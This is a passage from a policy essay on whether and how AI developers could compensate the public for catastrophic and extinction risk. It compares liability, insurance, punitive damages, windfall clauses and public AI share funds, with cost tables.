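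Price-Anderson follows Nozick's second rule, so someone who lives beside a reactor for 40 years without an accident receives nothing for the risk. Payments to host communities are closer to the third rule. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act offers a state that hosts the national spent-fuel store $10 million a year before the first fuel arrives and $20 million a year afterwards, if the state gives up its right to object to the site. Nevada, which Congress singled out in 1987, has fought the project instead. The larger payment is about $6 a year per Nevadan, which at a VSL of $10 million would justify a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1.6 million. The money would go to the state government rather than to the people near the site.

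### Making AI developers liable

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI. Developers alone would be liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a cap, even if they had not been careless, and would be legally required to buy insurance. Trout argues that the developers who succeed will tend to be those who most underestimate the danger. An insurance premium replaces an uncertain future cost with a definite one today. Insurers would also have reason to inspect developers and press for stricter rules.

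Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful and expects it would mainly make them do less. That may be the right result if the activity is too dangerous for the people exposed to it. A $200 billion cap would cover 20,000 deaths. Trout leaves strictly uninsurable risks to government schemes, but no government could compensate anyone for extinction.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants to make developers pay for uninsurable disasters before they happen. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. He would therefore have courts impose punitive damages, on top of ordinary compensation, after smaller accidents related to the uninsurable danger. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive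 Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion. It also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident of the same kind. If a court would add $10 billion to the award for the small accident, the developer expects to pay $1 billion (0.1 × $10 billion) and has a reason to spend up to that much on removing both dangers.

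If the small accident had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening first, the award would have to be $1 trillion, more than any developer could pay in cash. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to come with a warning. Courts would also have to decide which accidents count. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might be a mild form of losing control of AI, but using it to estimate the chance of a disaster would give a very rough figure.

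Punitive damages normally go to whoever sues, which under Weil's proposal would be the victims of the small accident. Other people the system endangered would benefit only if the threat of damages made developers more careful. The proposal is therefore a way to reduce the risk, not a reason to loosen the limit on the risk that remains.

### What the risk would cost

Under Nozick's third rule, developers would pay everyone on Earth for as long as they are exposed to the danger. The table shows the cost at a VSL of $10 million and compares it with the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which was at an annual rate of about $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

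| Yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone | Price per person | Price for 8 billion people | Compared with the two companies' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $8 trillion | 74 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $800 billion | 7 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $80 billion | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | $1 | $8 billion | 7% |

Paying people for a risk of 1 in 10,000 would take about 7 percent of the world's annual output, more than the two companies could pay. For a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, the payment would be less than their revenue, but both were making operating losses, so they would have to raise the money from investors or customers.

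People who already gain enough from AI would not need a payment. If each of ChatGPT's roughly 1.2 billion weekly users gains at least $10 a year, developers would owe money only to the other 6.8 billion people, and the price of a 1 in 1,000,000 risk would fall to $68 billion. But the VSL probably understates how much people would want to be paid to accept a risk of extinction, and the table includes nothing for future generations, because nobody can pay them.

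A yearly charge would reward safety, since halving a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 would save developers $40 billion a year. It would also give them a strong reason to dispute the risk estimate. If experts could only narrow the risk to between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000, the charge would be between $8 billion and $8 trillion.

### Sharing AI's profits

Existing proposals for sharing AI's gains mostly start from the companies' profits or shares, not from the size of the danger. An early one is the windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest rates that rise like those of an income tax:

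| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1 percent of the $2.41 trillion of earnings in the second band and 20 percent of the $2.32 trillion in the third, or about $488 billion. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that is $61 each. This is enough to justify a yearly risk of about 1 in 160,000.

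O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign early, while the promise is still cheap. Assuming a 1 percent chance of such profits and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, they estimate the expected cost today at about $650 million, 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. They grant that taxes might be better, but say that a clause needs only a company's agreement and can send money across borders.

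One reason given for the clause is that humanity will have borne the risk while AI was being developed. But the payment depends on a company's profit, not on the risk it created. A company that endangered everyone would owe nothing if it made a loss, or if its profit was below about $120 billion at today's world output.

Several proposals in 2026 would give the public shares in AI companies. In April, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund and recommended paying the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens, The Decoder reports. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June, senior American officials were looking into a similar plan, according to *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (Chen, 2026). In July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had floated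 the idea that leading AI companies each give up 5 percent of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants 50 percent, which *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) values at $7 trillion.

Mint's *Safety net cue* notes that Anthropic has committed 5 percent of its own shares to a "public benefit fund". The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026), which is hostile to the idea, reports that Anthropic would add 2 percent for every 50 percent it grows above a baseline. The money might go to charities or directly to "specific populations".

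The next table shows how much each person would receive if each fund were divided equally, one time, among 340 million Americans or among everyone in the world. *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, by Hill and Menke, gives the value of Altman's plan for six companies, including Google and Nvidia. Anthropic's figure is 5 percent of the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking on the stock market.

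| Fund | Value | Per American | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 5% of its own shares | $70 billion | $206 | $9 |
| Altman, 5% of six companies | $800 billion | $2,350 | $100 |
| Sanders, 50% of major AI companies | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $875 |

If split among everyone in the world, even Sanders's fund would not be enough to compensate people for one year of a 1 in 10,000 risk, and Anthropic's would not quite be enough for one year of a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. A fund that kept its shares and paid out only 4 percent a year could last indefinitely, but Altman's would then give each person $4 a year, enough to justify an annual risk of 1 in 2.5 million.

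The American plans would give nothing to most of the world. In the United Kingdom, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a national fund (Byrne, 2026, *A Piece of the Machine*), and Malaysia's prime minister has asked two ministries to study one. According to *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*, his government has not said how it would finance the fund. A country without a large AI company has no obvious shares to distribute, but its people face the same risk of extinction as Americans.

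Public shares also give the government a reason to want AI companies to grow fast, when it is supposed to be limiting the danger they create. The companies may see this as an advantage. Finance.ua's *OpenAI може передати частину компанії у власність адміністрації Трампа* (in Ukrainian) describes Altman's plan as partly an attempt to overcome political resistance, and *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation. A regulator who loosened a limit because the public held shares would confirm that suspicion, unless the dividends were large enough to compensate for the added risk.

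### Payment without consent

Paying people does not show that they agree. The plant's neighbour might refuse $1,000 and hold out for $4,000, and Nozick thinks the only accurate way to find his price is to bargain with him. Developers cannot bargain with 8 billion people. Nozick makes an exception for cases where agreement is impossible or too expensive, but it does not cover acts that people would fear even if they expected compensation, and risking extinction is an obvious candidate. He allows that a probability may be too low to frighten anyone, but adds that many such risks together can still cause fear. A separate payment scheme for each developer would therefore miss any fear caused by their combined risk.

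Voters could approve the risk and the payment together, which would be closer to consent. But the people they outvoted would get both whether they wanted them or not.

### Whether poor people would accept less

Many people with little money would take a small payment for a risk that a rich person would refuse. If developers paid each person only what they would accept, and 7 billion of the world's 8 billion people had a VSL of $1 million instead of $10 million, a 1 in 10,000 risk would cost $1.7 trillion a year instead of $8 trillion. The entire saving would come from paying poorer people less. Some of them would accept for the same reason a miner takes a dangerous job when the alternative is no job, so their acceptance would reflect their poverty more than the size of the danger.

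Refusing to let poor people accept such payments may not be kinder. For someone who lives on $3 a day, $1,000 a year would nearly double her income, and she might reasonably resent someone else turning it down for her. Paying everyone the same amount would address most of the worry, because poor people would then get more than the least they would accept. But it would also remove most of what developers save by paying poor people less, so they would be unlikely to volunteer to do it.

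### Promises that may never be kept

A looser limit exposes people to danger now, while most of the proposed payments would come later, if at all. By August, OpenAI's follow-up to its policy document included grants to 14 independent projects, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The Blaze reports that the details of Anthropic's fund may still change, and that the fund's value will rise and fall with the share price. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could escape a windfall clause through loopholes or clever accounting.

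If a promise of $10 a year has only a 20 percent chance of being kept, it justifies a risk of 1 in 5 million, not 1 in 1 million.

Price-Anderson handles the first layer of its payments better, since reactor owners must carry $500 million of insurance before any accident happens. A regulator could similarly loosen an AI limit only after money had reached the people at risk, and tighten it again if the payments stopped. Tightening would work only for systems that a developer can still switch off, which excludes any model already released for anyone to download.
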